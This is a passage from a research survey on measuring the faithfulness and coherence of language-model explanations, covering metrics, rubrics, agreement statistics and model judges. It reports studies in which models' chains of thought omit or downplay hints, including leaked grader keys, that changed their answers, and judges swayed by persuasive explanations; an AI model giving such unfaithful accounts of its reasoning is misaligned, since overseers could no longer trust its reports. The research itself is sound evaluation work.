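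None of the seven measures tested beat 0.5 on all four tasks with both models. The most reliable one, which paraphrases the chain of thought, was significantly better than guessing in five of the eight task-model pairs. Replacing the chain with dots scored 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.280 with Gemma 2 9B.

Two of the measures, simulatability and a check for inserted words, scored close to zero, much worse than guessing, because a pass-or-fail measure often gives both explanations the same result and a tie counts as a failure. The scores therefore show that these measures could not distinguish the explanations, not that they rated the unfaithful ones higher. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced pass-or-fail results with changes in probability, one measure rose from 0.030 to 0.752 on fact-checking. Part of such a gain comes from breaking ties, but it supports Jacovi and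 Goldberg's preference for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

The reference itself may not be fully reliable. On an analogy task, the altered models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one in fewer than half of the pairs, so the alterations may not have instilled the false facts. The main experiments also used small models, though versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters showed no clear improvement.

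*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures on explanations from four models. One averages three scores, one of which measures whether the model detects that information is missing after its own keywords are removed. The other, adapted from a check by Madsen and colleagues, tests whether editing the explanation to support a different answer makes the model give that answer. The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations.

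The two measures may agree more than their labels suggest. Dhaini and colleagues labelled the top quarter of explanations on the first measure faithful and the rest unfaithful. If the second measure passed 75% of the same explanations, the two would disagree on at least half of them, even if they ranked the explanations in the same order. Still, the choice of measure mattered in practice. When the researchers used the explanations that each measure rated most faithful as worked examples, Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 6 percentage points with the first measure and by 41 with the second, compared with randomly chosen explanations.

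It can also be unclear what a free-form explanation acknowledges. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) rescored the cases from *Lie to Me* in which a hint had changed the answer. A search for telltale phrases found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74% of them, the same search backed by a panel of three model judges found one in 83%, and Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 70%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models according to the panel and seventh according to Claude.

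The disagreement was greatest for hints that quoted a professor, where the phrase search gave an acknowledgement rate of 97% and Claude gave 54%. A typical chain of thought would mention the professor's suggestion, work through the chemistry and report arriving at the same option. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the hint. Claude rejected such cases because the text presents the answer as the result of independent work. Both readings are reasonable, since a model can mention an influence without admitting that it affected the answer. For hints that exposed an automated grader's key, the two rates were only three points apart. Young recommends reporting a range from several methods instead of a single figure.

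### Turning prose into a list

To try to avoid these difficulties, researchers can ask models for something other than prose. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models match invented clients with financial advisers and rate the risk of prompts. Each time, the model also named the three factors that had influenced it most. The researchers compared 13 prompt formats, 12 of which let the model name the factors in its own words. The other required it to choose from a fixed list of 18 client details for the matching task and eight kinds of risk for the rating task.

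To see what the fixed list achieved, they repeated the same queries and counted how many of the three positions changed.

| Task | Own words | Fixed names |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an adviser | 92.9% | 23.5% |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 85.8% | 24.0% |

They chose the fixed names. The improvement is partly an artefact, because "the client's age" and "how old the client is" count as different answers in free wording, and a fixed list prevents such paraphrases. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement this explains. Nearly a quarter of the positions still changed with the fixed names, and those changes must be real differences in the factors or their order.

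Fixed names do make each factor testable. Pawar and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency for facts in the input, whereas Basu and Chakraborty defined them for sentences of reasoning:

necessity = share of runs in which changing the factor changes the output

sufficiency = share of runs in which the output survives when the factor stays and the other changeable information goes

They used three runs for each score and averaged the results over eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and several settings of GPT-5.4.

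| | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's ranking with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the model's ranking with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Cases where an unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| The same for sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The correlations show that the lists contain real but limited information. The omissions are harder to interpret. Each client has 18 details and a list names only three, so with three runs per score, the strongest of the 15 unnamed details will often beat the weakest named one by chance. A risky prompt contained only three or four risks, which left little to omit.

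The structure determines the unit to replace, but not what to replace it with. When the experimenters replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, the risk rating still changed in about 31% of runs. The risk the model had identified was still present, so part of the measured necessity probably comes from the passage's wording or severity rather than its category.

A fixed list of names also leaves out much of what an explanation should convey. The explanation for the heart patient becomes "age, cholesterol, blood pressure", which does not tell the reader that these facts counted against heart disease or that they had to outweigh the ST segment. Such a list cannot express a cut-off, a connection between two facts, or a reason that its designers did not foresee, such as GPT-5.2's admission that it had chosen arbitrarily.

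The form of the request may also shape the content. Pawar and colleagues prompted the models to consider whether changing a factor would change the outcome, which is close to the test that followed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* suggests that the rationales it used to guide counterfactual edits may have reflected the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision. A model's good score for a list is therefore weak evidence about the prose it would write for an ordinary user.

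Mayne and colleagues asked for both forms, which is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the detail and makes the main claims explicit. But their scores do not show how much of the improvement in prediction came from the prose.

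## What "coherence" can mean

Faithfulness is hard to measure mainly because nobody can see how a model decided. Coherence looks easier to judge, since the whole text is there to read. But researchers use the word for at least five properties, and an explanation can have any one of them while lacking another. The examples in the table concern the heart patient and an invented school problem: Ana has 16 stickers, buys 3 packs of 14 and gives her brother 8, so how many are left? (The answer is 50.)

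| Property | Meaning | An explanation that has it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of contradiction | No claim conflicts with another. | "He is a man. He has chest pain. So he does not have heart disease." | Mutual support: if anything, both facts make heart disease more likely. |
| Validity | Each step follows from what came before. | "Ana has 16 stickers and buys 3 packs of 14. Next, we add 42 to 16, which makes 58." | Step coherence: no sentence explains the 42. |
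| Step coherence | The text has already supplied everything a step relies on. | "Ana has 16 stickers and buys 3 packs of 14. 3 × 14 = 32, and 16 + 32 = 48." | Validity: 3 × 14 is 42. |
| Smooth flow | Each sentence leads easily to the next. | "His heart trace is completely normal, which is reassuring. Its flat ST segment is the only abnormality, so heart disease is unlikely." | Absence of contradiction: a completely normal trace has no abnormality. |
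| Mutual support | The claims make one another more likely. | "Heart disease unlikely. Cholesterol normal. Age under 50." | Smooth flow: these are three separate notes. |

Validity also has a weaker meaning, under which a step only has to avoid contradicting the earlier ones. The choice of meaning matters a great deal outside mathematics. If a model says that a man doesn't have heart disease because he is under 50 and has normal cholesterol, its explanation is invalid in the strict sense, since such a man can still have the disease. The explanation is valid in the weaker sense, but so is any irrelevant statement that doesn't contradict the earlier steps.

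### Four criteria for a step

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the ways in which researchers grade written reasoning. They found no settled vocabulary, and sorted the existing criteria into four groups:

- Groundedness: the step agrees with the question and any evidence supplied with it.
- Validity: the step follows from the earlier steps, or at least does not contradict them. In mathematics and logic, researchers usually mean that the calculation or inference is correct.
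- Coherence: the earlier steps supply what the step relies on. This is step coherence.
- Utility: the step contributes to reaching the correct answer.

Suppose that a model solves the sticker problem in five steps and that only the first is free of faults.

| Step | Grounded? | Valid? | Coherent? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Ana starts with 16 stickers." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. "16 is an even number." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
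| 3. "Next, we add 42 to 16, which makes 58." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. "Her brother gets 6." | No | Yes, in the weak sense | Yes | No |
| 5. "58 − 6 = 50, so she has 50 left." | Yes | No | Yes | Debatable |

In step 5, a wrong subtraction cancels out the wrong number from step 4, and the model reaches the correct answer by luck. Lee and Hockenmaier describe two ways of judging a step's utility. Step 5 has utility by one, because it leads to the correct answer, but not by the other, because it isn't part of a correct solution. This kind of luck is common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a test in which the rate of invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics.

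In Lee and Hockenmaier's example of incoherence, step 3 of a solution includes "Next, we add 42 to 16", but the solution never explains the 42. The step is still valid, because a reader can work out from the question that 3 packs of 14 stickers make 42. The example shows why they distinguish validity, which is whether a step is logically correct, from coherence, which is whether the reader has been told enough. Many researchers treat coherence as a kind of validity because both compare a step with the steps before it.

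All four criteria apply to single steps, so an explanation can pass at every step and still fail to establish its answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) calls this the local–global gap. For example, "Ana starts with 16 stickers. Three packs of 14 hold 42. Answer: 50" contains two sound steps but never adds 16 and 42 or subtracts the brother's 8. The gap also occurs when the reasoning establishes the right answer but the model submits a different one. Lee and Hockenmaier would count an unsupported answer as incoherent, so their criteria can catch the gap, but only if the grader treats the answer as a step.

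Long reasoning traces cause a different problem, because models often correct themselves partway through. A correction contradicts the step it replaces, so Lee and Hockenmaier expect existing measures to give it a lower validity score. That penalty seems unfair when the correction fixes a mistake.

### How much a reader can fill in

Lee and Hockenmaier call judgements of coherence "inherently subjective and pragmatic". These judgements are pragmatic because they concern what a reader needs to be told, which logic alone can't settle. Lee and Hockenmaier's evidence comes from two projects that annotated explanations from the same collection, WorldTree V2. Dalvi and colleagues (2021) marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary, while Ott and colleagues (2023) marked it as unnecessary.

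The two projects may have had different purposes. Dalvi and colleagues were building trees in which each conclusion had to follow strictly from the facts beneath it, which requires stating even trivial premises. A single sentence also doesn't show how often annotators disagree. But Lee and Hockenmaier found no consensus on which steps a writer may leave out, and they blame this for the lack of objective measures of coherence.

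How much detail an explanation needs depends on who reads it and why. Suppose a model writes, "The child weighs 20 kg, so the dose is 300 mg," leaving out the rule of 15 mg per kilogram. A pharmacist who knows the drug can supply the rule, but a parent can't tell where the 300 came from. Even the pharmacist needs to see the rule when checking the dose for mistakes, because the model may have used the wrong one.

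Published definitions tend to leave this decision to the grader. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats skipped steps as a defect only if they were "essential". *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its top coherence mark only to reasoning with a "clinically appropriate progression". Both qualifications are sensible, but two graders could apply either definition correctly and still disagree about the dose.

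Writing out every step would not solve the problem. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who had checked models' reasoning for errors complained of abrupt jumps between steps, but also said that wordiness made the reasoning less coherent. They wanted shorter text that highlighted the assumptions and turning points. Some examined the initial plan, while others focused on key assumptions or signs of repetition, so a gap that troubled one person might not have mattered to another. Several lost track of how premises led to conclusions when a model corrected itself, which is some reason to mark down messy corrections.

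### Smooth flow

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that explanations should read like stories, with a beginning, a middle, an end and words that link the events. One of their measures shuffles the sentences and records the change in perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a language model finds the text:

continuity = (perplexity when shuffled − perplexity in order) ÷ perplexity in order

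Shuffling should damage a story more than a list. Lee and Hockenmaier also mention shuffling, as an easy way to make coherent reasoning incoherent, but the continuity score doesn't measure step coherence, at least for a list of independent facts. No sentence in such a list relies on another, so step coherence is perfect in any order, but the continuity score is low because the order hardly matters.

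One of Cedro and Martens's examples shows a risk of writing explanations to flow well. A program rates a 22-year-old tenant who wants to borrow €3,632 as a good credit risk, and a standard method estimates how much each fact contributed to the rating. In the narrative version, the program "starts by looking at" the size of the loan. The applicant's age then pulls the assessment the other way, and "building on that shift" the tenancy softens the concern further. But the estimated contributions are numbers that can be added in any order. The narrative version adds the sequence, so the smoother explanation is probably less faithful.

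Flow is also easy to fake. Cedro and Martens found that circular text could score as well as or better than real explanations on standard measures based on word frequencies or probabilities.

### Claims that support one another

Philosophers have studied mutual support for much longer, because some of them hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces several definitions. In 1934, A. C. Ewing required the beliefs in a coherent set to be consistent and each to follow logically from the others. Hardly any ordinary set of beliefs meets this standard. Suppose John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used and deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. These claims fit together, but none of them follows from the other two. C. I. Lewis's 1946 definition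 suits this case better because it requires only that the rest of the set make each claim more probable.

Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, based coherence on explanation instead. The theory has seven principles, given here in outline from the later version in Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*:

- Symmetry: if one claim coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first.
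- Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
- Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere.
- Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
- Contradiction: contradictory claims "incohere", meaning that they resist being held together.
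- Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact also incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
- Acceptability: whether to accept a claim depends on how well it coheres with the rest.

Competition, which was not in the 1989 version, distinguishes hypotheses that support each other from those that merely don't contradict each other. A meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have helped kill the dinosaurs, so the two hypotheses don't contradict each other, but scientists normally treat them as rivals.

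Thagard also wrote a program, ECHO, that applies the principles. It puts positive connections between claims that cohere and negative connections between claims that incohere, then spreads activation from the observations through the network until each claim's activation settles. It accepts the claims that end with high activation. Thagard applied it to Lavoisier's case for oxygen and Darwin's case for evolution, among others.

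Under Thagard's theory, heart disease coheres better with the heart patient's observations than a strained muscle does, although the model answered "no" to heart disease. The two hypotheses compete because each could explain his chest pain, but only heart disease could also explain the flat ST segment. The model based its answer on his age and normal cholesterol, which make heart disease less likely. Neither hypothesis explains these facts, so the theory's principles give them little or no role. The theory suits disputes between rival explanations of the same facts better than judgements about how common a disease is. It is also a way of deciding which claims to accept, so it does not directly yield a grade for a piece of text.

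### Two measures that disagree

Lewis's idea can be made numerical, but the probability that two claims are both true is not enough by itself to measure coherence, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Two witnesses who both name John as the culprit agree completely. If one instead says "John or James" and the other says "John or Mary", they agree less. Yet in each case, the probability that both statements are true is the probability that John did it.

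Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure in 1999 that compares this joint probability with what it would be if the claims were unrelated:

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

A value of 1 means that the claims are independent, and a higher value means that each makes the other more likely. In 2002, David Glass and Erik Olsson proposed measuring how far the claims overlap:

overlap measure = P(A and B) ÷ P(A or B)

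This measure runs from 0, when the claims cannot both be true, to 1, when they are always true together. The probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The two measures can rank the same cases in opposite orders:

| | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(A or B) | Shogenji's measure | Overlap measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare claims | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Common claims | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.39 | 0.71 |

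To see why, imagine that the claims describe 100 patients. Each rare claim is true of 10 patients, and both are true of 5. Each common claim is true of 60, and both are true of 50. Learning that one rare claim is true of a patient raises the probability of the other fivefold, from 10% to 50%, while for the common claims the probability rises only from 60% to 83%. But the common claims overlap more, since both are true of 50 of the 70 patients who fit at least one, compared with 5 of 15 for the rare claims. Shogenji's measure is therefore better for judging how strongly one claim is evidence for the other, and the overlap is better for judging how nearly the claims coincide. Looking for a better formula may not end the disagreement, because *Probabilistic measures of coherence* (Schippers, 2014) proves that no such measure can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements.

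Both measures suit testimony from several witnesses better than a single explanation. When several witnesses independently make the same unlikely claim, their agreement is impressive, and Shogenji's measure rises with each new witness. For a claim with a probability of 0.1, the measure is 10 with two witnesses and 100 with three. A model's explanation that made the same claim in three sentences would also score 100, although the repetition adds nothing. The overlap measure gives its maximum score to any repeated claim.

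Neither measure depends on the order of the claims, and neither do Thagard's principles. Shuffling the steps of the solution to the sticker problem would therefore ruin its step coherence but leave its mutual support unchanged. Claims can also support each other when some of them are false, as they do in the explanation based on the false rule that heart disease does not occur before 50.

### The same word in different studies

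Researchers were using "coherence" inconsistently before today's chatbots existed. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people had judged computer-generated text. The papers used 204 names for what the researchers counted as 71 distinct qualities. "Coherence" had eight different meanings, including good ordering, appropriate content, and a combination of fluency and grammar. "Fluency" had 15 meanings. Just over half of the papers defined none of the qualities they measured.

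The count of eight is a judgement. In a trial on ten papers, even the five annotators who agreed best with the others scored only 0.25 for agreement on which quality a paper had measured (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Much of the disagreement arose because the papers gave too little information, but it still means that nobody can say exactly how many meanings there were.

Howcroft and colleagues distinguish coherence from related qualities. Cohesion is how grammar and vocabulary link a text together, fluency is how well the text flows, and wellorderedness is whether the information comes in the right order. Coherence is whether the content is "well-structured, logical and meaningful". This definition still combines several qualities, since the solution with the unexplained 42 is logical but not well structured.

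Researchers have been slow to adopt shared definitions. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) offered a standard form for recording how people had judged a text, but Belz, Mille and colleagues (2024) reported that researchers still used widely differing names and definitions. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, then expanded the list of defined qualities to 111. They aimed to describe what researchers already measure, not what they should measure. Readers can use the list to see that two studies of "coherence" measured different things, but it gives no reason to prefer either.

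Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to sort the qualities named in 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 into this list, and had to add six qualities to it. In a sample of 50 papers that they checked by hand, only 21% to 36% of the mentions of an automatic measure included the quality it was meant to capture. They sorted the qualities by name, without using the papers' definitions, so two papers that use "coherence" differently would usually end up in the same category. The results therefore can't show how many meanings the word has now.

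Recent work on models' reasoning shows that the meanings still differ:

- In *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026), coherence is whether a reasoning trace reads as self-contained text. The instructions tell the grader to ignore whether the reasoning is correct.
- In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it is whether a trace sounds as if the model has settled on a solution, which a confident mistake could also do.
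- The clinical rubric combines step coherence with clear connections and an absence of contradiction.
- *Thinking in Character* (2025), on models that play fictional roles, combines logical connections, smoothness and an absence of contradiction in a single score out of five.

Combined definitions of coherence don't settle how to weigh their criteria against each other, a problem philosophers know well. In 1985, Laurence BonJour listed five criteria for a coherent system of beliefs, including consistency, the number and strength of the inferences that connect the beliefs, and a lack of unexplained anomalies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he said little about how to weigh them when one system does better on some and worse on others. The scale in *Thinking in Character* has the same problem. It gives three points to reasoning with "awkward transitions, minor logical gaps",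 or steps that don't flow perfectly, so a sound argument in clumsy prose can get the same score as a well-written one with a logical gap.

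## Scoring coherence with rubrics, human raters and model judges

The five-point scale in *Thinking in Character* is a rubric, a written guide for turning a judgment of a text into a score. Some rubrics describe what a text at each score looks like. Others consist of yes-or-no questions and a rule for combining the answers. For the sticker problem, a rater could check at each step whether the text has already supplied every number it uses. If the score is the share of steps that pass, a five-step solution in which one step uses an unexplained 42 would score 80%.

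Researchers usually have several people rate the same texts, because a score is of little use if it depends on who gives it. The share of texts on which the raters agree is easy to calculate, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In this invented example, two raters judge whether each explanation is coherent in two sets of 100. One set is mixed, and the raters find most of the explanations in the other coherent.

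| | Mixed set | Mostly good set |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters answer "coherent" | 40 | 80 |
| Only rater A does | 10 | 10 |
| Only rater B does | 10 | 10 |
| Neither does | 40 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the mostly good set, each rater approves 90 of the 100 explanations. If they did so at random, both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. They actually agree on 80%, which is slightly less. Because models' explanations usually read well, a high percentage of agreement about them can be no better than chance.

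### A rubric meant for any task

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric for explanations on any task, modelled on the rubrics teachers use to mark essays. It sorts explanations into three types. Each type after the first must meet all the requirements of the type above it in the table, plus more.

| Type | Components | Qualities of a good one |
|---|---|---|
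| Commentary | The choice made, and a reason for it | Grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
| Justification | Also evidence | Also plausible evidence |
| Argument | Also emotional appeals or qualifiers, such as "undeniably" | Also a clear stance |

A rater works down the table and stops at the first failure. The explanation that heart disease is unlikely because the heart patient is under 50 and has normal cholesterol and blood pressure contains a choice, a reason and evidence, so it is probably a good justification. If it also repeated the patient's age in an extra sentence, it would fail on conciseness, and the rater would have to call it a bad commentary without considering the evidence.

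Raters judge coherence by whether the explanation moves appropriately between ideas and makes sense as a whole. In one example, a passage doesn't say how Liu feels about science subjects. It is coherent to conclude from this that Liu's liking for chemistry is ambiguous, but not to conclude the same about cheese. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues also require an explanation to be cohesive, with suitable linking words, before it can count as coherent. The notes "Heart disease unlikely. Cholesterol normal. Age under 50." would therefore fail on coherence, although the claims support one another.

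The accompanying dataset, CUBE, contains about 26,000 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions cover common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and grading essays written by learners of English. Seven people and six models from 2024 wrote the explanations, and two experts rated 920 of them.

The experts' agreement on the type of explanation was 0.86 overall. It ranged from 0.81 for commonsense to 0.91 for fallacies, with 0.83 for reading comprehension and 0.89 for essay grading. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues devised their own measure of agreement, which gives partial credit (67% when one rater chooses commentary and the other justification) and, unlike kappa, does not subtract chance agreement. These figures are therefore less impressive than kappas of the same size would be.

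In the published counts, one expert classified 221 explanations as arguments and the other classified 422. With totals that far apart, the experts could have agreed on the type of at most 714 of the 920 explanations (78%), and Cohen's kappa for the types could have been at most 0.67.

Command R+, one of the six models, which the researchers also tried as raters, benefited even more from the measure. It scored 0.83 despite labelling 894 of the 920 explanations as justifications. The researchers noticed this and added a measure that penalises overuse of one label. On the new measure, Command R+ came last of the six, with 0.346, and GPT-4o came first, with 0.476. They used GPT-4o as their third rater.

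All three raters found few bad explanations. The models' bad explanations nearly always lacked conciseness, in about 97% of cases for open models and 99% for closed ones. Among the bad human-written explanations, those by the four general annotators more often failed on coherence, while those by the three language-assessment professionals mostly failed on grammar.

The type of explanation varied with the task. Essay grading produced the most arguments, probably because it leaves the most room for opinion. On every task except fallacies, wrong answers tended to come with commentaries and right answers with justifications. This pattern is hard to interpret because, under the stopping rule, any wordy or ungrammatical explanation counts as a commentary, however good its evidence. The rule also helps explain why nearly all the bad explanations were commentaries, since raters check six of the eight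 qualities at the commentary stage.

### How much of the rubric is independent of the task

Before using the rubric, raters have to decide what the task is, who the explanation is for and what it should achieve. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues assumed an audience of researchers in a formal academic setting, where "Answer A. lack of fluency, incorrect clauses and missing words" fails on word choice. The same text would be fine as a teacher's note in the margin of an essay, so the right answer to the rubric's question about word choice depends on the setting.

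Conciseness has the same problem, since the rater has to decide which sentences the reader needs in order to understand the answer. Grammar depends least on the task, but it is also the weakest evidence about the reasoning.

The rubric is general partly because of what it leaves out. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues dropped fidelity, consistency and transparency because these were too specific to how AI models work. Raters also ignore whether the answer is correct, and the researchers acknowledge that the rubric does not explicitly assess the quality of the reasoning.

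The four tasks are also more alike than they seem, because each has a fixed list of options and the first component of every explanation states the option chosen. A model that explains how it summarised a news story may have no such choice to state, so the rater would have to classify its explanation as "none" and stop. Rubrik may well be a good general rubric for explanations of multiple-choice answers in English, but that scope is much narrower than all tasks.

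### A rubric for one field

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAMIND*, built a rubric for mental health instead. Their benchmark draws on 13 datasets, with tasks such as recognising distorted thinking, judging the severity of depression from online posts and choosing a counselling strategy. The failure that concerns them most is a conclusion stronger than the evidence. Take this invented explanation:

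> She has slept badly since her exams and feels low. These are symptoms of depression, so she has severe depression.

The explanation contains a choice, a reason and evidence, and its sentences connect well. It could pass every question in Rubrik's commentary and justification stages unless the rater found the evidence implausible. But under the mental-health rubric, inferring a severe disorder from two symptoms is an unsupported leap.

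A model judge, GPT-5 mini, divides each piece of reasoning into units and gives it a score for logical coherence:

- **2:** Most units have clear support from the case or from earlier units.
- **1:** Some units are weakly connected, or there are minor leaps.
- **0:** Many units are disconnected or contradictory, or rest on unsupported leaps.

The judge also labels how each unit relates to the case and the earlier units, which yields two rates:

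irrelevance rate = irrelevant units ÷ all units

contradiction rate = contradicting units ÷ all units

None of the labels marks a leap, so leaps have no separate rate and affect only the three-level score. This omission is odd because the benchmark is mainly about leaps.

The table shows the results for five of the models. Xiao and colleagues trained Mindora, a small model, specifically to avoid overstated conclusions.

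| Model | Accuracy | Coherence (0–2) | Irrelevant units | Contradicting units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindora | 54.7% | 1.06 | 0.65% | 1.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.0% | 1.05 | 1.38% | 4.10% |
| Llama 4 | 48.8% | 0.93 | 0.92% | 0.49% |
| o4-mini | 45.9% | 0.89 | 0.64% | 1.01% |
| Qwen-plus | 45.6% | 0.87 | 3.06% | 2.63% |

DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself most often but has almost the highest coherence score, because Xiao and colleagues gave zero to any reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Dividing each model's coherence score by its accuracy gives between 1.9 and 2.1, close to the maximum of 2, so the coherence column is mostly a second measure of accuracy. (DeepSeek-R1's result is slightly above 2, so the two columns can't cover exactly the same answers.) When the researchers compared only correct answers, Mindora's reasoning was still shorter and less often irrelevant than that of the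 model they had trained it from.

A careful explanation of a wrong answer thus scores zero under this rubric, whereas Rubrik's raters would judge it as if the answer were right. Either choice is defensible, but the resulting coherence scores aren't comparable.

Two trained evaluators, one of them a counsellor with over 3,000 hours of practice, gave the same coherence score to 85% of 100 samples. One sample they scored differently involved a footballer who had played well but described a "terrible game". The evaluators agreed that the model had identified the right kind of distorted thinking, but disagreed about whether it should lose a point for repeating the player's phrase "bad game" as though it were a fact.

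On an earlier set of 70 samples, the model judge matched the evaluators' agreed coherence score every time. This is surprising because two trained people differed on 15% of samples. Most of the 70 may have been easy cases. For informativeness, the judge agreed with the evaluators on 86% of samples but kappa was only 0.48, which shows why kappa is worth reporting.

### How well model judges match people

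Human ratings are expensive. For *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) had five people rate each of 3,500 explanations of commonsense answers on eight criteria, 140,000 ratings in all. They then tested whether four models of the time could rate the explanations instead. Raters judged coherence only as part of "well-written", a criterion that also covered grammar and fluency.

Rank correlation measured how closely each model's ratings agreed with those of the majority of the human raters. It is 1 when two sets of ratings put the explanations in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. GPT-4o had the highest average correlation, at 0.72. The highest correlation any model reached was 0.93 for whether an explanation contrasted the possible answers, but only 0.54 for whether it contained unnecessary information.

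Replacing one of the five human raters with a large language model barely changed agreement within the group, so by that measure, the model looked like an ordinary rater. But a panel of two people and a model had a correlation of 0.83 with the original majority, compared with 0.89 for three people. Brassard and colleagues advised against replacing people entirely.

Newer judges are still better on some criteria than on others. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and several model judges rated explanations of software failures. Judges and people agreed well on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested a fix, but less well on whether it was brief enough, and the people were never unanimous about brevity. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.48 between judges and people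 on whether a plan for checking an explanation was sound. People also agreed less with one another on this criterion, and the researchers left it out of their official scores. In both studies, the weaker agreement may be due to the criterion rather than the judge.

Few studies report agreement on coherence separately by task. *SimXAI* (2026) does, for a system that answers users' questions about predictions of sentiment or heart rate. Its model judge agreed with people on the coherence of answers more than 80% of the time for both kinds of prediction. Agreement was less consistent on whether a user's question depended on the earlier conversation, at about 90% for sentiment and 77% for heart rate. The coherence result is encouraging, but these percentages are not corrected for chance, and 80% agreement can correspond to a kappa of 0.60 or one below zero.

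Law seems to be harder for model judges. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) concerns passages selected to explain predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. Several model judges agreed only modestly with a legal expert on whether the passages were sufficient, with kappas between 0.2 and 0.4. These figures are unreliable because they come from only 30 documents.

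Model judges can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), coherence scores from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B correlated at 0.82, but no judge's scores correlated significantly with those from a user study. The closest correlation was 0.498 (p = 0.10). These figures imply only about a dozen data points, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Andersson and Wang (2026), in *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, also found that people and a model judge sometimes disagreed about the quality of explanations of code and software requirements.

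A judge can also correlate perfectly with people without ever giving the same score, if it marks every text one point lower than they do. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model judges on general grading and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people. It then compared each judge's kappa with the average kappa between people, which was 0.801, and some leading models were close to it. Kappa is more relevant for a pass mark, because a judge that is one point too strict will fail texts that people would pass.

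### A plausible explanation can change the verdict

Model judges often see an answer and its explanation together. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanation affects the judges' verdict on the answer. They gave 14 models that can read images a series of questions, each with an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, and a proposed answer. The models decided whether each answer was correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

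The researchers kept the answer the same and changed only the text beside it. In different versions, the judge saw:

- no explanation
- a plain justification of the answer
- the chain of thought that had led to it
- an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques
- empty filler in the style of an explanation
- a chain of thought about a different question

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
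|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones, so their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and barely reflected the change.

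Cai and colleagues separated the two effects with signal detection theory, a method for distinguishing how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily it answers yes:

discriminability = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

criterion = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

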